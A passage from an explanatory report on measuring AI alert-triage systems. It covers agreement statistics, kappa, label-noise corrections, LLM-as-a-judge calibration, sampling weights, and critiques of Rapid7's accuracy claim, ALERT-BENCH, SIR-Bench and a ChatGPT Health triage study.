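Positive percent agreement is 40 ÷ 44, or 90.9 percent, and negative percent agreement is 171 ÷ 176, or 97.2 percent. The system misses 7 of the 51 action-needed alerts, or 13.7 percent, which is more than the 9 percent that positive agreement might suggest. The person missed six of those seven too, so they count as agreements. Agreement can also understate the system's performance, since the system was right in eight of the nine disagreements.

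The pair is still much more informative than overall agreement. In another example from the guidance, two tests each agree with the older method on 96.5 percent of subjects, but the positive percent agreement is 67.8 percent for one and 97.6 percent for the other.

Both measures also change with the base rate. If the 220 alerts included four times as many harmless ones, and the person and the system were as accurate as before, positive percent agreement would fall from 90.9 to 76.8 percent. The person would wrongly escalate 16 harmless alerts instead of 4, and the system would correctly dismiss most of them, but those dismissals would count as disagreements. An agreement figure from one site therefore can't be assumed to hold at another.

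### Checking only the disagreements

The FDA advises against using discrepant resolution to calculate accuracy or agreement. This is its term for accepting the label wherever the system and the person agree, and sending only the disagreements to an expert.

In the example, the expert would examine nine alerts and agree with the system on eight. Overall agreement would rise from 95.9 to 99.5 percent, and the system would appear to have missed 1 of the 46 alerts that needed action, or 2.2 percent. The six alerts that both the system and the person missed would remain hidden, because nobody checks the 171 alerts that both dismissed.

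The procedure can only raise agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even replacing the expert with a coin flip would improve the result. With nine disagreements, coin flips would raise agreement to about 98 percent on average.

In the chest X-ray trial at five NHS sites, experts also reviewed only the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed. The trial's count of 31 significant misses is a minimum, because it leaves out any finding that both overlooked.

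To fix this, one design in the guidance applies the reference standard to a random sample of the agreements as well as to every disagreement. In the example, a team could check one in three of the shared dismissals, or 57 alerts. On average, it would find two of the six hidden misses. Each would have a sampling weight of 3, meaning it represents three alerts, so the estimate would be six shared misses. With so few cases, an estimate from a single sample could easily be off by several.

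### Cohen's kappa

Many evaluations report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own share of escalations but spread them over the alerts at random.

In the invented month, the system decided 9,602 alerts by dismissing or escalating them, and its verdict matched the reference label on 9,179, or 95.6 percent. The system escalated 5.36 percent of the decided alerts, and 1.10 percent needed action. By chance, both would say "escalate" on 0.0536 × 0.0110 = 0.06 percent of alerts and "dismiss" on 0.9464 × 0.9890 = 93.59 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 93.65 percent, and

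κ = (0.9559 − 0.9365) ÷ (1 − 0.9365) ≈ 0.31.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A program that dismisses everything would score exactly 0, so kappa does expose it. However, kappa treats both kinds of error alike. Among its decided alerts, the invented system makes 7 misses and 416 needless escalations. If those two counts were swapped, with the same 99 correct escalations, kappa would still be 0.31, but the system would be dismissing 81 percent of the alerts that needed action.

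Kappa also depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the decided alerts needed action and the system were just as accurate on each kind, kappa would be 0.89. Kappa is more useful for comparing the two reviewers, because a low value can be a sign that they understand the definition differently. The team should still check how often the reviewers agree on the alerts that at least one of them marked as action-needed.

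### How small labelling errors swamp a rare class

Careful, blinded reviewers still make mistakes. Suppose that the reviewers in the invented month recognise all 120 action-needed alerts but wrongly mark 0.5 percent of the 9,880 others as action-needed. This adds 49.4 false labels on average. The system dismisses 91.9 percent of harmless alerts. If the reviewers' errors are random, 45.4 of the false labels therefore fall on dismissed alerts and are wrongly counted as misses.

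measured miss rate = (7 + 45.4) ÷ (120 + 49.4) = 52.4 ÷ 169.4 ≈ 31 percent

The true miss rate is 5.8 percent. With these labels, even a flawless triage system would appear to miss 29 percent. The false positive rate would stay close to 4.2 percent, because 49 wrong labels make little difference among 9,880 alerts.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same effect in simulations of medical AI. They assumed that an LLM reads radiology reports to decide which of 10,000 patients have a disease. With 1,000 true cases and an LLM that wrongly labels 10 percent of healthy patients as ill, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to catch only about 53 percent of cases. (The abstract says 5 percent, but the results section and the arithmetic give 10.)

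This kind of error makes the system look worse than it is. Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they can make it look better. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 6 of the 120 action-needed alerts as harmless. If those errors are random, the measured miss rate stays near 5.8 percent. But reviewers and the system may misjudge the same alerts. If all six were among the system's seven misses, the measured rate would be 1 in 114, or 0.9 percent.

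Using two reviewers, and a third to settle disagreements, greatly reduces random errors. If each reviewer wrongly marks 0.5 percent of harmless alerts, independently of the others, at least two of the three will make the same mistake on fewer than one of the 9,880 on average. Real reviewers' errors aren't fully independent, so the benefit will be smaller. Reviewers can also recheck every alert labelled action-needed, about 169 here. Unlike discrepant resolution, this selects alerts by their label alone, regardless of the system's verdict. It doesn't catch real cases mislabelled as harmless, so the team should also recheck a random sample of alerts labelled harmless.

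### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a team knows how often its labeller errs, it can correct the measured rates. The standard method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that action-needed labels come from two sources, real cases that the labeller recognises and harmless ones that it gets wrong:

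labelled share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity here is the share of action-needed alerts that the labeller marks correctly, and specificity is the share of harmless alerts that it marks correctly. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

To correct a miss rate, the team applies the formula to the dismissed alerts to get the number of misses, then to all alerts to get the number that needed action. In the example above, sensitivity is 100 percent and specificity is 99.5 percent. The correction reduces the apparent number of misses from 52.4 to 7 and the apparent number of alerts that needed action from 169.4 to 120.

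This works so well only because the example assumes the team knows the labeller's error rate exactly. The next table shows what happens if the team's estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Invented month: assumed rate of false labels | Corrected misses | Corrected action-needed alerts | Corrected miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4% | 16 | 130 | 12.4% |
| 0.5% (true value) | 7 | 120 | 5.8% |
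| 0.6% | 0 (formula gives −2) | 110 | 0% |

Estimating a rate of 0.5 percent to within 0.1 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 19,000 harmless alerts with known labels, nearly twice as many as the month contains. For a rate this low, making fewer labelling errors is usually better than correcting for them afterwards.

### AI models as labellers

Because human labels are expensive, many teams use another AI model to label alerts instead, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. That model can read all 10,000 alerts in the hypothetical month, but its error rate may be far higher than 0.5 percent.

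MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLMs to look for faults in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these LLMs flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and that a second LLM failed to corroborate 94 percent of them. The second LLM could be wrong too, but a check of 4,002 flags confirmed only 24 (0.6 percent). The team then softened the instructions, chose a suitable model for each type of fault, and in most cases required several runs of the same model to agree before flagging anything. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were real.

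Those changes suit MagicSchool, whose analysts had too many flags to read. They would be risky for labelling triage misses, because requiring unanimity can also discard real cases. All 570 invented severe failures in the team's safety check still triggered flags, but the team had designed them to be unambiguous, so the check provides little evidence about subtle failures.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to AI labellers. People label a calibration set, which gives estimates of the AI's sensitivity and specificity, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

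[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the labelled share among n alerts, θ is the corrected share, q₀ and q₁ are the AI's specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and action-needed alerts in the calibration set. When θ is close to zero, the last term in the brackets almost disappears. More AI labels shrink only the first term, so the precision soon depends on how many harmless alerts people have labelled.

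Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines when the correction fails. The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the labeller separates the two classes. When it is small, the correction magnifies any error in the estimated rates. The denominator can also differ between the systems being judged. One AI judge scored 0.38 on this measure when grading one model's biology answers but only 0.09 when grading another's. Using the same calibration for both models can then make the worse one look better. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. A team that compares two versions of a triage system should therefore calibrate its AI labeller separately on each.

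The same problem can arise within a single system. Suppose the labeller's false-label rate in the invented month is 0.5 percent overall but only 0.4 percent on the dismissed alerts, which tend to be easier. The labeller would mark about 43 dismissals as action-needed. Correcting with the overall rate would subtract 45 and leave no misses, although there are seven. Error rates can also change over time. The pass rate on one of MagicSchool's checks fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day because a vendor had upgraded the model doing the checking.

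Fiedler finds that a method called PPI++ copes better with weak labellers. It starts from alerts that people have labelled and uses the AI's labels only as an adjustment:

estimate = share in the human-labelled sample + λ × (AI's share on the other alerts − AI's share on the human-labelled sample)

The method sets the weight λ to reduce the variance. If the AI's labels are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small set labeled by both humans and AI with a much larger set labeled only by AI.

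A team may only need to know whether a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by moving the limit to allow for the labeller's errors:

adjusted limit = false-label rate + (sensitivity − false-label rate) × original limit

If the limit is 1 wrong dismissal in 1,000, and the labeller catches every alert that needs action but wrongly marks 0.5 percent of the others as action-needed, then a system at the limit would have about 0.6 percent of its dismissed alerts marked action-needed. A system with no wrong dismissals would have 0.5 percent, so the test has to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

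Using AI to reduce human labelling can also make trials longer. In one experiment in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), an AI labeller was right 81.56 percent of the time and people checked some of its labels. One method used about 70 percent fewer human labels but needed 8,943 test sessions before it could stop, compared with 3,045 with perfect labels. A hospital or factory with few alerts might need months to collect the extra cases.

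*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates an LLM's error rates from its repeated answers to the same items. Under certain conditions, this requires no human labels, but it relies more heavily on the statistical model being right. The FDA guidance raises the same concern about medical tests, where different statistical models can fit the data equally well but produce very different estimates of accuracy. Repeated answers are also unlikely to expose a mistake the labeller makes every time. If the labeller and the triage system use the same LLM, they may share such mistakes.

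An AI labeller is more useful for finding possible misses than for counting them. People can check every dismissed alert that it marks as action-needed (about 52 in the example with a 0.5 percent error rate) to confirm which are real misses. They can also check a random sample of the unmarked dismissals to see whether the labeller is overlooking others.

### Rapid7's 99.93 percent

Accuracy figures are often published without the source of the labels or the denominator. In March 2025, the security company Rapid7 (2025) wrote that its AI-driven triage "operates with 99.93% accuracy" and saves more than 200 analyst hours a week. In late April it announced the feature for customers of InsightIDR, its security monitoring product, under the headline *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Accuracy*. The text of that announcement (2025) also called the figure a "benign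 alert closure rate". By 2 May, "99.93% Accuracy" in the headline had become "99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy" (2025). A later Rapid7 press release says the triage "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy".

These wordings could describe at least three different rates. The last column applies each one to the invented month, with its 120 action-needed alerts.

| Possible meaning of 99.93% | What it would measure | Possible misses in the invented month |
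|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that were right | Agreement rate | 0 to 7 (0 to 5.8%) |
| Share of benign alerts that the system closed | One minus the false positive rate | 0 to 120 (0 to 100%) |
| Share of closed alerts that were benign | One minus the share of wrong dismissals | About 6 (5%) |

"Benign alert closure rate" is most naturally read in the second sense, which gives no information about missed attacks. The third sense would give a buyer more information, but it isn't a miss rate either. Where fewer than 7 alerts in 10,000 are real attacks, a system that dismissed every alert would score above 99.93 percent in any of the three senses.

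It is just as unclear how the alerts were labelled. Rapid7 says that analysts in its managed security service validated the triage, but it doesn't say whether they saw the AI's verdict first or rechecked closed alerts. It cites 4.8 trillion alerts a week in the April text and more than 8 trillion in the May version. People can't have labelled that many by hand, so the percentage must come from a sample or from automatic records. If a closed alert is recorded as benign unless someone reopens it, those records have the same flaw as the network centre's feedback.

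The product may well be good. To find out, a buyer could ask Rapid7 for a set of alerts that investigators had confirmed as real attacks without relying on the AI's verdict, and ask how many of them the AI had closed.

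## Choosing the mix of normal, false-alarm, low-confidence and action-needed test cases

The sample of alerts that a team chooses to label affects every rate it measures, sometimes more than the quality of the system does.

A random sample mirrors real traffic, so it contains very few action-needed alerts. A random 400 of the invented month's 10,000 alerts would include about five on average. About three in four such samples would contain none of the system's seven misses, so the team would usually measure a miss rate of zero for a system that misses 5.8 percent.

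A larger random sample solves this but takes a great deal of labeling. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a team needs at least 299 action-needed alerts with no misses. At the invented base rate of 1.2 percent, it would have to label about 25,000 random alerts to find that many. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every alert, that would take more than 8,300 hours of work. At the base rate of 0.01 percent that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the team would need about 3 million alerts.

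The alternative is an enriched sample, which contains a larger share of rare alerts than real traffic does. It needs far fewer labels, but the raw rates measured on it can be badly wrong.

### How a balanced sample distorts the rates

Suppose the team picks 100 alerts at random from each of the four groups in the invented month. The low-confidence group has 380 harmless alerts and 20 that needed action, so a sample of 100 would contain, on average, 95 harmless alerts and 5 that needed action. The table contains fractions because it shows these averages.

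| Invented balanced sample | Dismiss | Escalate | Uncertain | Fallback | Total | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 98 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 |
| False-alarm | 70 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 15 |
| Low-confidence, no action needed | 47.5 | 19 | 23.75 | 4.75 | 95 | 4 |
| Low-confidence, action needed | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Clear action-needed | 2 | 92 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 1 |

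The last column is the sampling weight:

weight = alerts in the group that month ÷ alerts sampled from the group

The month had 8,000 normal alerts and the team sampled 100, so each one stands for 80. To recover the true rates, the team multiplies every count by its weight before dividing:

miss rate = (1.25 × 4 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4 + 100 × 1) = 7 ÷ 120 = 5.8 percent

false positive rate = (0.5 × 80 + 20 × 15 + 19 × 4) ÷ (100 × 80 + 100 × 15 + 95 × 4) = 416 ÷ 9,880 = 4.2 percent

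| Invented balanced sample | Raw rate | Weighted rate (same as the full month) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement rate | 77.3% | 91.8% |
| False positive rate | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Miss rate | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Uncertain rate | 9.3% | 3.2% |
| Fallback rate | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Share of wrong dismissals | 1.5% | 0.08% |

Most of the raw rates make the system look worse than it is, because false-alarm and low-confidence alerts give it the most trouble and make up half of the sample but only 19 percent of the month's alerts. But the raw miss rate makes the system look almost twice as good as it is. The system dismisses a quarter of the low-confidence alerts that need action, and such alerts make up 20 of the 120 action-needed alerts in the month but only 5 of the 105 in the sample. A team therefore can't assume that a test with many difficult alerts gives a cautious estimate of the miss rate.

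Some teams might leave out low-confidence alerts because reviewers struggle to agree on them. In the invented month, this would lower the measured miss rate to 2 percent (2 of 100), about a third of the true rate. Weighting can't correct for this, because the sample would contain no low-confidence alerts to weight.

Weights also go out of date. If a new detection rule doubled the number of false-alarm alerts to 3,000, their weight would rise from 15 to 30 and the false positive rate from 4.2 to 6.3 percent, even though the system handled each kind of alert as before. A team can use the same arithmetic to predict how the system would perform at another site, as long as the alerts in each group are about as difficult there.

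### Sampling before anyone knows the answer

A team can't pick 100 false-alarm alerts from live traffic, because only the low-confidence group is recognisable before a review.

Closed cases already have labels, so a team can build a balanced set from them. But those labels reflect only the problems people found, so an attack everyone overlooked will be recorded as harmless. Old records can also reveal the answer, for instance in an analyst's closing note or a later entry showing that someone blocked the attacker's address. The team should give the system only the evidence that existed when the alert arrived.

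For live traffic, the team has to group alerts by what it knows before the review, such as the detection rule, the severity, a flag for incomplete evidence and the system's verdict in shadow mode. Sampling each group at its own rate is called stratified sampling. The verdict is especially useful for grouping because all the misses are among the alerts the system dismissed.

In the invented month, the team could label all 913 alerts that the system didn't dismiss, all 195 low-confidence dismissals, and a random 1 in 10 of the other 8,892 dismissals. That is about 2,000 alerts, a fifth of the month's total. The low-confidence dismissals would contain five misses, each with a weight of 1. The 1-in-10 sample would contain 0.2 misses on average, each with a weight of 10, so the estimated total would average seven misses, which is the correct number.

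The team can reuse these labels to score a new version of the system. The weights stay the same because they depend on how the team chose each alert, not on the new version's verdict. The test is no longer fair once developers have used the same alerts to improve the system.

### How large weights widen the margin of error

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one sample. In the 1-in-10 sample above, every miss the reviewers find adds ten to the estimated total. There are two misses to find among those 8,892 dismissals:

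| Invented month: misses found in the 1-in-10 sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 81% | 5 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 18% | 15 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 25 | 18.1% |

None of these samples gives the true rate of 5.8 percent. Most give a lower rate, and about one in five gives at least twice the true rate.

The typical size of such an error is known as the standard error. When errors are rare within a group, the standard error of the estimated number of errors in it is roughly

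√(true number of errors × (weight − 1)).

For two misses and a weight of 10, this is √18, or about 4. A weight of 1 gives zero, because the team has then labelled the whole group. To combine several groups, the team adds the terms under the root. This allows a comparison of different ways to estimate the seven misses:

| Sample from the invented month | Alerts labelled | Largest weight on a miss | Standard error, in misses |
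|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 400 | 25 | 13.0 |
| Balanced, 100 from each group | 400 | 4 | 3.9 |
| By verdict, with 1 in 10 of the easier dismissals | about 2,000 | 10 | 4.2 |
| By verdict, with 1 in 2 of the easier dismissals | about 5,550 | 2 | 1.4 |

The balanced sample does well with only 400 alerts because it includes every clear action-needed alert from the month. Building such a sample requires alerts that are already labeled, so it can be used for closed cases but not for live traffic.

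The balanced sample is much less efficient for estimating the false positive rate. Each escalated normal alert has a weight of 80 and adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. The sample contains an average of 0.5 such alerts, so whether the estimate includes those points is a matter of chance.

The usual remedy, often credited to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is to sample each group in proportion to its size times √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the group's error rate. To measure the invented system's false positive rate with 300 alerts, the team should take about 128 normal, 136 false-alarm and 36 low-confidence alerts. For the miss rate, about three quarters of the alerts should be low-confidence and the rest clear action-needed, since only those two groups contain misses. The best mix depends on which rate is being measured, so a team that needs both should work out the group sizes for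 each. The team won't know the groups' error rates beforehand, but a small pilot sample is enough for a rough guess.

### Easy and hard cases within a group

Weighting corrects the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that the sampled alerts are typical of their group. Suppose the invented month's 100 clear action-needed alerts consist of 80 textbook attacks and 20 slow, quiet ones, and the system misses two of the quiet ones and none of the others. If a test set sampled 100 textbook attacks from this group, it would show no misses there, and the weighted miss rate would be 4.2 percent instead of 5.8. With the same group sizes and weights but 50 attacks of each kind, the system would miss five on average, and the weighted rate would be 8.3 percent.

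Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978 in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. A test that separates very ill patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on the patients doctors need it for, who have early disease or another illness with similar symptoms.

Later researchers tried to measure how much this matters using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) found that this ratio was about three times as high in studies that compared known patients with healthy people as in studies of ordinary clinical patients. For example, a test that appears to be right for 90 percent of both groups has a ratio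 of 81. If the true ratio is a third of that, the test is right for only about 84 percent of each group. *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes et al., 2006) estimated a nearly fivefold difference for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but few studies had this design, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no difference.

Security teams are also tempted to rely on well-documented attacks and simulated break-ins, which are the easiest action-needed alerts to collect but tend to be more obvious than the ones analysts argue over. A team can reduce this problem by sampling confirmed cases at random instead of picking the most memorable ones. It should also include harmless alerts from the same detection rules as the attacks.

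### What ALERT-BENCH contains

Tsegai and colleagues took their 1,247 alerts from ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that replays recorded activity from a company network through a log-monitoring system. An agent receives one alert and has to search the logs for the rest of the evidence. They used a four-day recording and sampled attack alerts by phase of the attack and harmless ones by detection rule. They stayed close to the recording's proportions, ending up with 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones.

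The five common agent designs missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts, while the researchers' own system, AIDA, missed 3.1 percent. All six systems judged the same alerts with the same underlying model and search tools, so the comparison is fair. The table compares AIDA with Direct-Prompt, the best of the five common designs, in different phases of the attack.

| Attack phase in ALERT-BENCH | Attack alerts | Missed by Direct-Prompt | Missed by AIDA |
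|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guessing the names of hidden web folders | 126 | 40 | 2 |
| Scanning WordPress websites for weaknesses | 94 | 47 | 1 |
| Scanning for open services (3) or gaining administrator rights (2) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **225** | **91** | **7** |

Web scanning accounts for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed 1.4 percent of those but four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Tsegai and colleagues rightly warn that five alerts are too few to support a conclusion. But because nearly all the alerts are web scans, the overall miss rate of 3.1 percent is essentially a miss rate for web scans. An intruder with administrator rights is usually a much bigger problem than someone scanning a website, and ALERT-BENCH provides almost no evidence about whether AIDA would detect such an intruder.

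The sample also has no harmless alerts from the two web-server rules that raised 220 of the attack alerts. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed everything else would miss five attacks (2.2 percent) and have no false positives. AIDA missed seven and had 12 false positives. The agents didn't know about this pattern, so their results are still informative. However, the two rules respond to failed web requests, which ordinary broken links also cause, and the sample doesn't test whether AIDA would recognise those as harmless.

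Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA, with the same instructions, on 337 alerts from a second recording that included password cracking and data theft. Only 5.93 percent of these, or about 20, were attack alerts. AIDA missed one attack alert, after a search that returned only the original alert, and escalated two harmless ones. This is better evidence that AIDA can handle different attacks, although 20 attack alerts are few and both recordings belong to the same family of datasets.

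### Re-weighting SIR-Bench

The agent's 14 misses among 475 real attacks in *SIR-Bench* were not spread evenly. These counts are calculated from the published percentages:

| Attack type in SIR-Bench | Real attacks | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brute force (repeated password guessing) | 135 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 186 | 5 | 2.7% |
| Malicious file execution | 54 | 2 | 3.7% |
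| Misconfiguration | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| **Total** | **475** | **14** | **2.9%** |

A company can weight these rates by its own mix of attacks. If misconfigurations made up 60 percent of its attacks, unauthorised access 20 percent and the other two types 10 percent each, the expected miss rate would be 4.6 percent instead of 2.9 percent. For a company that mostly sees password guessing, it would be below 2 percent. Both estimates are rough because there were so few misses of each type.

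An overall rate should equal the weighted average of its group rates, so comparing the two is an easy way to check published results. The misses for the four types add up to the overall total of 14, but the false positives don't match. The rates for the four types imply about 100 needless escalations among the 319 harmless alerts, while the overall result is 85. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the false positive rate is best treated as somewhere between 27 and 31 percent.

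The paper also compares the agent with human analysts and says they typically catch 85 to 90 percent of real attacks. That range comes from the records of working security teams, not from analysts who investigated the 794 test cases. The teams' alerts may have been easier or harder than the test cases, and the teams worked under time pressure that the test didn't reproduce. A fair comparison would give analysts and the agent the same cases.

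### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied four details of each of the 60 vignettes: the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading reassurance or false alarm from someone else, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This gave 16 conditions per vignette and 960 answers.

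ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had independently decided which levels were correct. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and the main results come from those. ChatGPT Health chose the correct level in 93.0 percent of answers about semi-urgent cases and 76.9 percent about urgent ones, but only 48.4 percent about emergencies. In the remaining 33 of 64 emergency answers (51.6 percent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

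All 64 of those answers concern four vignettes and two diagnoses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Emergency vignette | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---:|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |

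Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. If the main result had included these answers, the share of emergency answers that conveyed too little urgency would have been 33 of 192, or 17 percent. With only the textbook cases, it would have been zero. The same product gave all the answers within a few days, and the difference comes only from the choice of emergencies.

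These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because that rate also depends on how common each kind of emergency is among them. The study does show a serious weakness in handling emergencies that become dangerous gradually. In one asthma answer, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing and then explained it away.

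The main result also leaves out borderline cases. The study's supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, includes a patient who twice had a numb arm for about 15 minutes. The doctors accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours, because the right choice depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient quickly. When both levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7 percent of the time. If the doctors had accepted only the emergency department, those answers would have counted as misses.

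Two press accounts differ from the paper. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the product told 64.8 percent of "safe individuals" to seek immediate care. In the paper, this is the share of answers about nonurgent cases that recommended more care than necessary. Most of those answers suggested a scheduled doctor's visit, and none suggested the emergency department. Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) described a single patient with both ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, but in the paper these were separate cases.

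### OpenAI's reply and the effect of the answer format

OpenAI objected that the study didn't represent how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Health Underestimates Medical Emergencies, Study Finds* (2026), a spokesperson said the study tested immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas real conversations often include follow-up questions that can change the assessment. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was still improving the product and was offering it only to a limited number of users.

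There is some independent support for this objection. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six other AI models and changed the format of the question and answer. These are the results for the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
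|---|---|---:|
| Original | One of four levels, plus an explanation and a confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into the four levels. Every answer to an emergency case that they scored as not urgent enough fell into the 24-to-48-hour level, but many of these answers were more cautious than that level implies. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. Because the judges had instructions to score only the main recommendation, the 50 percent figure depends partly on how they turned conditional advice into a single level.

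However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI didn't offer it in their region. Answers to the asthma vignette without test results were also poor in every format, although the doctor who audited them didn't agree that this patient needed the emergency department. The results show that format matters a great deal, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely.

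Follow-up questions don't guarantee better decisions either. Riddle also reports on an Oxford study in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots and then chose the right next step only 43 percent of the time. OpenAI responded that the study used an older version of ChatGPT.

A team testing an alert triage system can avoid much of this argument by giving it the same instructions, evidence and possible verdicts as in live operation. If the live system can return "uncertain" but the test forces it to choose between dismissing and escalating, the test will count guesses that the live system would not have made.

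### Repeated and near-duplicate cases

The 960 answers in the ChatGPT Health study are not independent, because they come from 16 variations of each of 60 vignettes. If ChatGPT Health misjudges an asthma attack because the patient can still speak in full sentences, it will probably do so whether the patient is a man or a woman. Testing another 16 variations of that vignette would show more precisely how it handles that patient, but not how it handles other emergencies. The 60 vignettes also overlap, because they describe 30 patients, each with and without test results.

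A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = answers ÷ (1 + (answers per vignette − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same vignette. If ρ is 0, every answer counts as a new case, and if it is 1, all answers to a vignette are the same, so 960 answers count as only 60. The four emergency vignettes had 15, 13, 0 and 5 answers out of 16 that were not urgent enough, which gives a correlation of about 0.6. The 64 emergency answers therefore count as about six independent ones. Even six is an overestimate, because the vignettes cover only two diagnoses.

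Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the vignettes to test whether details such as race or a friend's reassurance changed the advice, and comparing answers to the same vignette is an efficient way to do that. Their statistical tests accounted for the repetition. The figure of 33 of 64 is misleading only if a reader treats it as coming from 64 different emergencies.

*SIR-Bench* has a similar structure. Its 794 cases are variations on 129 real incident patterns, or about six per pattern. An LLM produced the variations by changing details such as names, regions and timing, and sometimes the attacker's technique. Security engineers then rejected about 15 percent of them as unrealistic or lacking evidence. The agent's 14 misses could come from two or three patterns, which would mean it has a few serious weaknesses, or from 14 different patterns, which would mean its errors are more scattered and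 harder to fix. The paper breaks the misses down by attack type but not by pattern, so readers can't tell which. The researchers also averaged the results over ten runs, which shows how consistent the agent is but adds no new incidents.

Near-duplicates can also leak from development into testing. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 alerts that they kept out of the test, but those alerts came from the same four-day recording. A single web scan can raise hundreds of near-identical alerts, so some of the 170 probably had close copies among the 1,247 test alerts. The second recording is therefore a cleaner test. A team should put all alerts from one incident on the same side of the split, or use an earlier period for development and a later one for testing.

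Some near-duplicates have opposite labels. Tsegai and colleagues found three attack alerts whose log lines were identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number. All three were among AIDA's seven misses. The log line alone is not enough to distinguish such alerts, so they belong in the test only if the system can search the surrounding activity, as AIDA could.

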